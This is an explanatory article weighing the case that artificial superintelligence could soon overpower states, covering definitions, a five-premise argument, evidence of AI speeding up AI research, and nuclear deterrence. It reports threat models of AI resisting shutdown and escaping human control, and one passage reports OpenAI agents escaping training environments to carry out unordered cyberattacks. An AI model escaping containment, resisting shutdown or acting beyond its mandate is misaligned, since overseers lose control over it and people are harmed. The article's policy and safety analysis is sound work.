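# Is artificial superintelligence a near-term security threat to states and institutions? The case for and against

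## What counts as superintelligence, as near-term and as a threat to a state

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, from science and programming to planning and persuasion. Nobody has built one, but some researchers, company leaders and officials believe that ASI could be built within a few years and could overpower, capture or disable governments, either under the control of a hostile state or faction or acting for itself. Others think that the technology is much further off, that it would spread slowly enough for states to adjust, or that talk of a security threat will push governments into a dangerous race. The two sides often argue about different things because "superintelligence", "near-term" and "threat" each have several meanings.

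### Superintelligence and its neighbours

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This excludes a system that only matches a good expert, and also one that excels in a single field, no matter how well it performs there.

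Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold than ASI. It means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions differ on how far below ASI it sits. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts AGI at roughly the level of the median human and sets a very high bar for ASI. An ASI would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, comparable to a whole research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would finish perhaps ten times faster. The 2010 cut-off prevents the experts from building an ASI and using it to solve the problem. The report describes a continuum between AGI and ASI with no sharp line, so any date for the arrival of ASI is partly a matter of convention. It also stresses that an ASI would be neither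 omniscient nor omnipotent, since physics and the inherent difficulty of some computations would still limit it. People arguing about security can easily slip from "smarter than everyone" to "able to do anything", which does not follow.

Official texts use "AGI" and "artificial superintelligence" inconsistently. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), "AGI" means systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is very close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, "artificial superintelligence" need only match human performance across most domains, provided that it can also work autonomously for long stretches and might modify itself in ways that escape human control. Superintelligence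 as the bill defines it could therefore be easier to build than AGI as the report defines it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes AGI as a family of concepts with different strategic implications, and attributes much of the apparent disagreement over dates to differing definitions.

AI that is superhuman in a single field is not new, and it is distinct from ASI. Morris and colleagues proposed a scale in 2024 that grades AI systems by performance and generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces it in a table. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess engine Stockfish are at the highest level, "superhuman", as narrow systems. A general system at that level would be ASI, which is listed as not yet achieved.

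Today's leading models are harder to place. They are general, and they are well ahead of individual experts in some kinds of work. Genewein and colleagues list among recent results a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also list the autonomous discovery of nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, each of which could let an ordinary user gain wider control of a machine. Yet the same generation of models still gets some questions wrong that most people find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to about 86% when a model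 had to be right every time across repeated attempts and close variants of a question.

That gap separates these models from ASI under any of the stricter definitions. It is less clear how much the gap would limit a model in a conflict, because 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, and an attack on a computer network needs little of that. The gap is also not fixed, since Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over the previous six months.

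Suppose a company trains a model that outperforms every human hacker but has poor judgement. It cannot identify which targets matter, wrongly predicts how a government will react to an attack and fails to stop when it should. *Superintelligent*, a 2016 reference entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and other editors, grades machines domain by domain, from subhuman to strongly superhuman and optimal (meaning that better performance is impossible). It reserves "superintelligence" for a system with one of the top two grades in every cognitive domain. The hacking model has such a grade only in hacking, so it is not an ASI.

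Such a system could still be very dangerous. A human team can supply the judgement it lacks, and that one skill could do widespread damage to a state whose tax office, power grid and army all depend on networks. Much of what worries officials requires no more than this. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a laboratory could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans, at the touch of a button. But narrow skill and general judgement are harder to separate than the hacking example suggests. Breaking into a well-defended network takes patience, deception and guesses about what the defenders will do next, so a model that beat all hackers at every kind of intrusion would probably have acquired a fair amount of judgement.

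Five years is a reasonable definition of "near-term". The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to prepare for the possibility that someone develops AGI or ASI "in the coming five years". Counted from December 2026, that period ends in December 2031, and many large weapons programmes take longer than that to deliver anything. Some people who warn about ASI are less specific. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that on many estimates AGI is likely "within the next few decades or even sooner". A reader could accept that and still expect nothing decisive before 2032. According to a profile of Mitre by the think tank RAND, where he works, he and his co-author Joel Predd did not try to guess whether AGI would come in a few years, in a few decades or never.

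### What makes something a threat to a state

Security analysts commonly break a threat into capability, intent and vulnerability. If any one of these is close to zero, so is the threat. A neighbour poses little threat if it has no army or no wish to invade, and even a hostile, well-armed one may fail against good defences. Mitre adds that governments act on what they believe about a rival's capabilities and intentions, and can misread both.

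An ASI could endanger a state without any human intending it. If a general uses an ASI to blind an enemy's radar, the intent is the general's, but if the system does it without orders, it is not obvious that anyone intended anything. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill puts a "loss-of-control scenario" on the same list of incidents as weaponisation by a foreign adversary, and most of its tests for loss of control require no intent. A system need only subvert a shutdown mechanism or operate beyond the scope its designers intended, and the second test is broad enough to cover many ordinary malfunctions. Mitre likewise counts an AI that resists being turned off as a national security problem, alongside the ambitions of rival states. One could argue instead that a danger without human intent is a hazard, like an earthquake, and that "security threat" is the wrong name for it.

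This is reasonable because an adversary, unlike a flood, searches for the weakest point in a defence. A machine that pursued a goal and treated the defences as obstacles would do the same, whether or not anything inside it deserved the word "intent", and this ability to adapt is what matters to a defender. If "intent" means a stable tendency to steer towards outcomes that harm the state, the three-part definition still works for a machine. The usual remedies may not work, however, because deterrence and negotiation both assume an opponent who has something to lose and will say what it wants.

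A threat can endanger at least three things: a state's survival, its government and its institutions. A state's survival is in danger when it could cease to exist as an independent country, through conquest or mass destruction. Its government is in danger when the people who lawfully hold office could lose power to others, as in a coup, even if the country itself survives. Institutions are the bodies through which a state governs or citizens hold it to account, such as ministries, courts, armies, parliaments, electoral systems and the free press. An attacker can cripple one of these for a month, or corrupt it permanently, without affecting the rest.

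Superintelligence could threaten a state's institutions without threatening the state itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes in *Situational Awareness* a dictator whose robotic police and army obey him perfectly, making coups and popular revolts impossible. That government would be more secure than any before it, but its courts, parliament and press could no longer check its power. The two threats also require different evidence. A successful attack on a ministry's network shows that one institution is vulnerable, but it is very weak evidence that an AI could conquer the country.

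### Where the claim comes from

Bostrom's book gave the argument its modern form. He argued that if one project reached superintelligence well before the others, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. For about a decade, mostly philosophers and AI researchers discussed this argument.

Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essays turned it into an argument about American security. His main analogy is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 of its own. He reasons that superintelligence would do decades of research in a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, perhaps even against a country with nuclear weapons. He concludes that the United States and its allies must get there first.

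In November of that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on the security implications of trade with China, endorsed the idea in an official report. All 12 members voted for the report, whose first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted Congress to authorize and fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to direct the secretary of defense to give the project's supplies national priority.

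A more measured RAND paper by Mitre and Predd, published in early 2025, sets out five problems that AGI would pose. The first is a "wonder weapon", for example a cyber strike so complete that the victim cannot retaliate. The second is a systemic shift in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AI at scale. Mitre notes that in military history adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first, which fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's picture. Third, AI might guide non-experts through making dangerous weapons. Fourth, it might become an independent actor that its makers no longer control. Fifth, the race itself might cause instability, as states arm or strike early out of fear. This last problem could arise without superintelligence if governments believed it was coming.

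### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for treating ASI as a near-term security threat runs as follows.

1. Developers may build ASI within about five years.
2. ASI would provide the means to overpower, capture or disable a state.
3. Someone would use those means, or the system itself would.
4. Institutions would not adapt in time.
5. Treating ASI as a security threat now does more good than harm.

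Critics rarely reject all five, and it helps to know which one a given critic has in mind.

The philosopher David Thorstad and the blogger Tom Reed argue against an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI builds ever better AI. Rendall and colleagues, who take the possibility seriously, call their pieces perhaps the strongest on the other side. Even if Thorstad and Reed are right, they have ruled out only the fastest route to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe three others: larger versions of current systems, new kinds of AI, and very large groups of AI agents working together.

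The leading doubter of the second premise is the political scientist James Fearon, who contributed a chapter to the RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Rendall and colleagues summarise him as arguing that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even an ASI would struggle to overcome. Other sceptics expect spies to erase any lead before its owner can exploit it.

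Hardly anyone denies the third premise outright, since states and factions have usually found a use for new weapons. Rendall and colleagues collect some of the reasons to discount it. Rapid growth might ease the scarcity that countries fight over, and AI might help rivals monitor arms agreements and make binding promises. These changes would weaken the motive for war between states, but they would do little to reduce the danger from a leader who wants to rule at home without opposition, or from a system that acts on its own.

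Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as "normal technology", dispute the fourth. On this view, as Genewein and colleagues put it, even AGI might have effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, at a pace that societies can absorb. Rendall and colleagues also report the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant idea must pass through procurement and production before it changes anything. This is a strong point, but such delays can help attackers as well as defenders, because slow procurement can hold up the patch that would have stopped a new weapon as well as the weapon itself.

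Rendall and colleagues disagree with the fifth premise, or at least one version of it. They consider ASI a very serious danger and so oppose racing to build it, because a rival could win, the race could start a war, and haste could make humanity lose control of the technology. They want the United States to put safety first, both alone and with others, and they see little sign so far that China is bent on a race to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner has much the same fears but calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful and wants a healthy American lead. Mitre thinks each remedy worsens a different problem, since a crash programme might spur China to race and a moratorium might let another country pull ahead. People who accept the first four premises can therefore still disagree about whether treating ASI as a security threat means building it faster, building it more slowly or simply preparing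 better.

### How probable the conclusion has to be

Governments can prepare for a threat without being certain it will arrive. They buy air defences against attacks they think unlikely, and Mitre argues for preparing on the grounds that AGI is plausible and its consequences would be profound.

But the probability that every premise holds falls quickly as premises are added. Suppose someone gives each of the four factual premises a 70% chance. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. (The 70% is illustrative; nobody has measured it.) On these numbers, a person who finds each step likely should think the whole story unlikely, but should still be alarmed, because a one-in-four chance that someone or something overpowers a state would top the agenda of any defence ministry. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. It is about 66% if each premise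 has a 90% chance, and about 6% if each has a 50% chance.

The premises are not independent, though, and the truth of one can make another more or less likely. An ASI that could outperform an entire research field, as Genewein and colleagues' definition requires, would be much more likely to find a way to disable a state than one that met only the senators' definition. If it arrived through a sudden feedback loop, institutions would also have less time to respond. Each premise should therefore be estimated *given that the earlier ones are true*. Someone who starts with 70% and then assigns 85%, 90% and 80% ends at about 43%. But if the approach of ASI frightened governments into serious preparation, so that the fourth premise fell to 30% while the others stayed at 70%, the total would be about 10%. Four separate estimates of 70% are compatible with any total from 0 to 70% when nothing is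 known about how the premises affect each other.

The fifth premise should be left out of this multiplication because it is a judgement about costs and benefits, and because policy affects the other four premises. A crash programme to build ASI would make the first premise more likely to be true and might leave less time for the adaptation in the fourth. Someone can favour cheap precautions even if they put the total at 3%, or oppose a race despite putting it at 60%, because a race would raise the figure.

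Evidence about current AI needs the same sorting. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the closed environments in which the company was training them and carried out cyberattacks. The attacks bear on the third premise, since the systems did damage that nobody had ordered, and they exposed weaknesses in the victims' defences. They do not show that ASI is five years away or that an ASI could bring down a government. Criminals' use of chatbots to write ransomware is even weaker evidence about ASI, because hospitals and ministries would need better security against it even if AI never improved again. Harm from current systems counts as evidence about ASI when it reveals a trend that is likely to continue, such as rising skill at intrusion or repeated failure to contain agents. The same standard applies to sceptics, because a model's trouble with coffee mugs is good evidence about that model but rather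 weak evidence about its successors.

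## Whether superintelligence could arrive within a few years

No existing model could outperform an entire research field at everything, so the first premise depends on how fast models are improving and whether that pace can last. Most people who expect ASI within five years expect AI to do much of the work of developing it. The evidence for their view became much stronger in autumn 2026, although most of it concerns work that a computer can check automatically.

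### How AI could speed up its own development

Developers improve a model by thinking of changes, writing code, running experiments on large numbers of chips, and using the results to decide what to try next. Recursive self-improvement begins when AI does enough of this work to speed it up. The next model then arrives sooner and is better at research, so the model after that arrives even sooner.

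Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips, software twice as good lets it run twice as many AI researchers on them, and each doubling of total research effort to date yields *r* doublings in software quality. Each doubling in quality then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if *r* is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1.

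If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes a year. If *r* is 0.5, the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months, and progress from the loop keeps slowing. Nobody has a reliable value for *r*. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, discussed a more careful model in which the question is still whether the feedback could sustain itself.

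David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that we should expect a weak loop, partly because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The chip industry, for example, needed about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971 to keep up the same pace of improvement. But this example is weaker evidence for his conclusion than it seems. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly 21 times over those years, which puts *r* near 5. Research can get much harder and still leave enough return to drive a loop, provided that effort keeps growing. AI software may have a much lower *r* than chips did.

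Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess. But whether gains are linear depends on the units used to measure them. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. If he is right, the linear gains in chess partly reflect how chess ratings work. His argument would equally undermine claims that AI is improving exponentially, or twice as fast as before.

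Computing power is a harder limit to overcome. AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and for their experiments, and building chip factories takes more than better software. If a company has a thousand times as many of these AI researchers but can run only twice as many experiments, most of the new researchers will be waiting to run theirs. They might learn more from each experiment by choosing experiments better, but nobody knows how much more.

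Good judgment is hard to train. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This works when a computer can check the answer, but much less well when success is vague or slow to appear, as when choosing a new research direction. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) makes this point. If humans still had to do a fifth of the work at their current speed, AI could make the whole process at most five times faster, even if it did the rest instantly.

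Testing many ideas might make up for some of the missing judgment. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues find promising directions by giving Claude, the company's model, ten ideas and seeing which ones work. This is practical when each test is small, but not when each test is a full training run that occupies a data centre for months.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's investigation of whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup came from AI. METR's researchers worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

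The main public measurement of the speed-up uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of successive models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In extracts that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR adds that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change. Its best guess, which is very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

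In informal polls, staff guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, but the guesses could be consistent with a twofold overall speed-up. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole job goes about twice as fast.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, including the most important claim, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat printed in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He gave the respectable reason that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

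The philosopher Toby Ord has made the best-known objection to the test scores, the part of the evidence that outsiders can check. One of the models, Claude Mythos, had a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from 80,000 Hours, contrasts this with a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who notes that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic did not redact. Both points seem right. Ord's figure falls inside METR's broad range and just below the confidence interval for the scores, so he has weakened the public evidence without refuting the finding.

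Part of the change may also come from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Its gains look smaller when compared with rivals' models than with its own earlier ones. According to Ramez Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. A third economist, Karthik Tadepalli, checked METR's result against public data hoping to cast doubt on it, and says he ended up convinced.

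A larger worry is that the index covers tasks that are easy to mark. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI also found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much. The index can also understate acceleration. METR notes that scores on mathematics tests have barely accelerated, even while AI has been solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

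Humans still run the process. According to McCandlish, METR concludes that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and most of the gain comes from using AI as an assistant. But this is changing. Anthropic reports that Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026, and about a quarter by August, under supervision.

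METR saw nothing likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, including shortages of chips, data or ideas. It is not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up, meaning two years of progress in one year. In August the company reported a speed-up of less than two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. In November Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold, citing the current pace and what it expects of its next models.

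If AI progress held steady at twice its old pace, ASI would arrive within five years only if it had been at most ten years away at the old pace. If it had been 30 years away, progress would have to average six times the old rate from now until the end of 2031. That is likely only if AI progress enters a feedback loop in which each advance speeds up the next.

### How long a task a model can finish

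*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's other November report, updates the best-known chart of AI progress. The chart tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs for the task. The model itself usually takes much less time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method in an earlier version. METR pays professionals to do a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

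P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. A model does not pass everything below that line and fail everything above it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved roughly a third, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

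*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50% horizon and reported that it had been doubling about every seven months for six years. It now doubles about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR had to add much longer tasks to measure this, because its older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

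METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and for people who failed them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. He could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also distort the trend.

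A 3.6-month doubling multiplies the horizon by about 10 each year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.1), and a seven-month doubling by about 3.3. If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and a working year is 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 50-fold, or 5.6 doublings, to reach a working year. That takes about 20 months at the faster rate, until the summer of 2028, and about 39 months at the slower rate, until early 2030. If the starting figure is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the dates move by about four and eight months respectively, and both still fall before the end of 2031.

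A horizon of one year would not show that ASI exists, since the model would still fail half of the tasks of that length. The comparison is also with a competent newcomer to the project, and METR stresses that an experienced insider often works much faster. ASI in the demanding sense has to outdo a whole research field. The tasks are also "clean", with a clear goal and a score that a computer can usually work out, while the hard part of a year's research is often deciding what the goal should be. Still, a model with that horizon could do a great deal of a laboratory's engineering, so it would be stronger evidence that the loop is working than that ASI has arrived.

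The November update also included some tasks that require judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tests are small, but the first is close to the work that a self-improving system would have to do.

### What happens on real research

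OpenAI has released the most detailed figures on how AI performs in an AI company's daily work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the unaided success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on the shorter ones.

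The agents' success rate varied widely by task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar reported in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* that agents still struggle with experiment planning and research judgment, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite these weaknesses. OpenAI disclosed in September that its research division was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August. By October the median researcher was using agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices.

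Naam thinks such data discredit the charts behind most talk of imminent superintelligence. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, AI can complete tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, even after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He accepts that METR may have measured performance on a benchmark correctly, but objects to people reading the results as measurements of work.

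However, a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take 18 months at the recent rate. Naam knows this, and his more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, but OpenAI's own published numbers also support his claim. If METR's curve is fitted to the four success rates above, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes in March to about two and a quarter hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to about 16. This is a crude fit with two points for each date, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But it suggests that Naam and the people he criticises can both be reading the evidence correctly, because agents now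 complete much longer tasks about half the time, while the length of task they can do dependably has hardly changed.

Reliability matters most if AI is to do research without people. If each step of a ten-step project succeeds 80% of the time, the whole project succeeds only about 11% of the time unless something catches the errors. Reliability matters less when a human is supervising. Suppose an agent succeeds 46% of the time on a task that takes a researcher three hours, and briefing it and checking the result takes ten minutes. A researcher who tries the agent first, and does the work by hand when it fails, spends 107 minutes on average instead of 180. If briefing and checking take an hour, the average rises to 157 minutes, saving only 23. Low success rates are therefore compatible with the speed-up that METR found, as long as people can spot mistakes quickly.

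Research without a fixed method is harder for agents. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by Narayanan and Kapoor in August 2026, presents two case studies. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an earlier test by METR on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six models the already very fast program and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The best two gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. By METR's uncertain estimate, each 1% gain by humans had cost roughly $2,500 in labour, so even the better agents were not clearly cheaper than people.

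The models in that test, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are no longer the best, but newer models do not seem to have closed the gap, at least in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capability index. Proponents of a fast loop can answer that a company needs only a model that speeds up the slowest parts of its research, not one with an employee's all-round competence. That may be enough to start the loop, but the models would have to acquire the missing judgment along the way to reach ASI.

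### What forecasters expect, and of what

Some of the people who follow this evidence most closely think superintelligence could arrive within two years. Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies build it within the next year at about one in three. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, says METR's Anthropic report made him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so the evidence surprised him, and he may have overcorrected.

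Other early dates are for milestones short of ASI. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, projects from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that the research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Either could happen on schedule without ASI following soon after, if *r* is low or chips are scarce.

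The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is the most detailed public account of how superintelligence might arrive within a few years. In its darker ending, AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027 and humans have lost any real chance of controlling it. Whether events are keeping up with the scenario depends on the measure. It has AI doubling the pace of research in early 2027, and Anthropic may be a few months ahead of that. But Naam estimates that the original forecast for the length of tasks AI completes in real work was more than a hundred times too high. The AI Futures Project has since revised its dates.

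AI researchers as a group used to expect a much longer wait. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When researchers were asked instead when machines could fully take over every occupation, the 50% date moved to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Neither date is a firm estimate, since the wording alone shifted the answer by 69 years, and the survey predates all the evidence above.

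The early forecasts depend on more than the measured trends continuing. For ASI to arrive within a year, progress would have to spread very quickly from tasks a computer can grade to tasks that require the judgment models still lack, and METR's small tests show little sign of that so far. Arrival within five years is more plausible. Even at the slower doubling rate, the time horizon would pass a working year well before the end of 2031, and companies would have several more generations of models to find out whether judgment improves along with other abilities. On this evidence, a government could reasonably doubt that ASI will arrive by then, but it would have no good grounds for ruling it out.

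## One state or company far ahead of all others

If someone builds ASI before 2032, one company in one country will probably have it first. The most ambitious version of the second premise, that ASI would provide the means to overpower a state, depends on this head start. In that version, the leader would use its ASI to invent weapons that even a nuclear-armed rival could not resist. The main difficulty is that armies need much longer to build and deploy weapons than an ASI might need to design them, and the leading developers are only months ahead of their competitors.

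### What makes an advantage decisive

An ordinary military or economic lead, even an enormous one, can fall short of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which would let its holder impose its will on all rivals. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and a much larger economy, yet it cannot safely invade the country and has failed to make its government give up its nuclear weapons.

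*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage by whether nuclear deterrence survives. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many ways, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, but nuclear deterrence would remain intact. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, so only this advantage is decisive against every rival. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and subnuclear dominance could be enough to conquer one that also lacks a nuclear-armed protector. A state with ASI could therefore threaten the survival of dozens of countries without having a decisive strategic advantage.

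Faster economic growth would take a long time to produce either kind of dominance. Aschenbrenner thinks growth in the leading country could reach tens of percent a year. Suppose its economy grows by 30% a year and its rival's by 3%. After one year, the leader's economy has grown by about 26% relative to its rival's, which is not enough for conquest. After ten years, it has grown about tenfold relative to its rival's, but the example of North Korea suggests that even this would not be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons.

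### From faster research to a disarmed rival

*Situational Awareness* argues that billions of automated scientists could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robot factories would then build the weapons they design in huge numbers. Better sensors would find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and each missile still launched would face thousands of interceptors. Without a working deterrent, the rival would have only as much security as whoever was ahead chose to allow.

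Hendrycks and colleagues list several of the same weapons and add a "fog of war machine", which would generate elaborate deceptions to hide what its owner was doing. They compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of Mexico. The comparison is imperfect, because Cortés also had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, and a smallpox epidemic weakened the Aztecs.

The evidence for the research step comes mostly from work that a computer can check, whereas a new sensor, for example, has to work in physical conditions such as seawater. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but argues that a decisive advantage wouldn't require godlike advances. By his own figures, a century of progress would take a decade, so a lead of 20 to 30 years, like the coalition's over Iraq in 1991, would take two to three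 years to build. A twelve-month lead would yield only ten years of progress. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is evidence that such a lead can bring dominance below the nuclear level, but little evidence that it can bring a strategic monopoly.

Production is harder to speed up than design. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon notes that a new kind of drone swarm would need factories, training and thousands of small decisions, made by people who disagree and keep information to themselves. Karl Mueller, another contributor, assumes that major armed forces would need more than a few years after AGI arrives to adopt it widely. Robots that build more robots might greatly shorten the delay, but someone would still have to build the first ones. Cyberweapons need no factory, which is why Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months might be decisive if the first superintelligences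 could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. Before 1945, the stronger side usually won a war between great powers. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the outcome. To avoid this contest, a state with ASI would have to destroy or disable its rival's whole arsenal in one strike, or build a nearly perfect defence.

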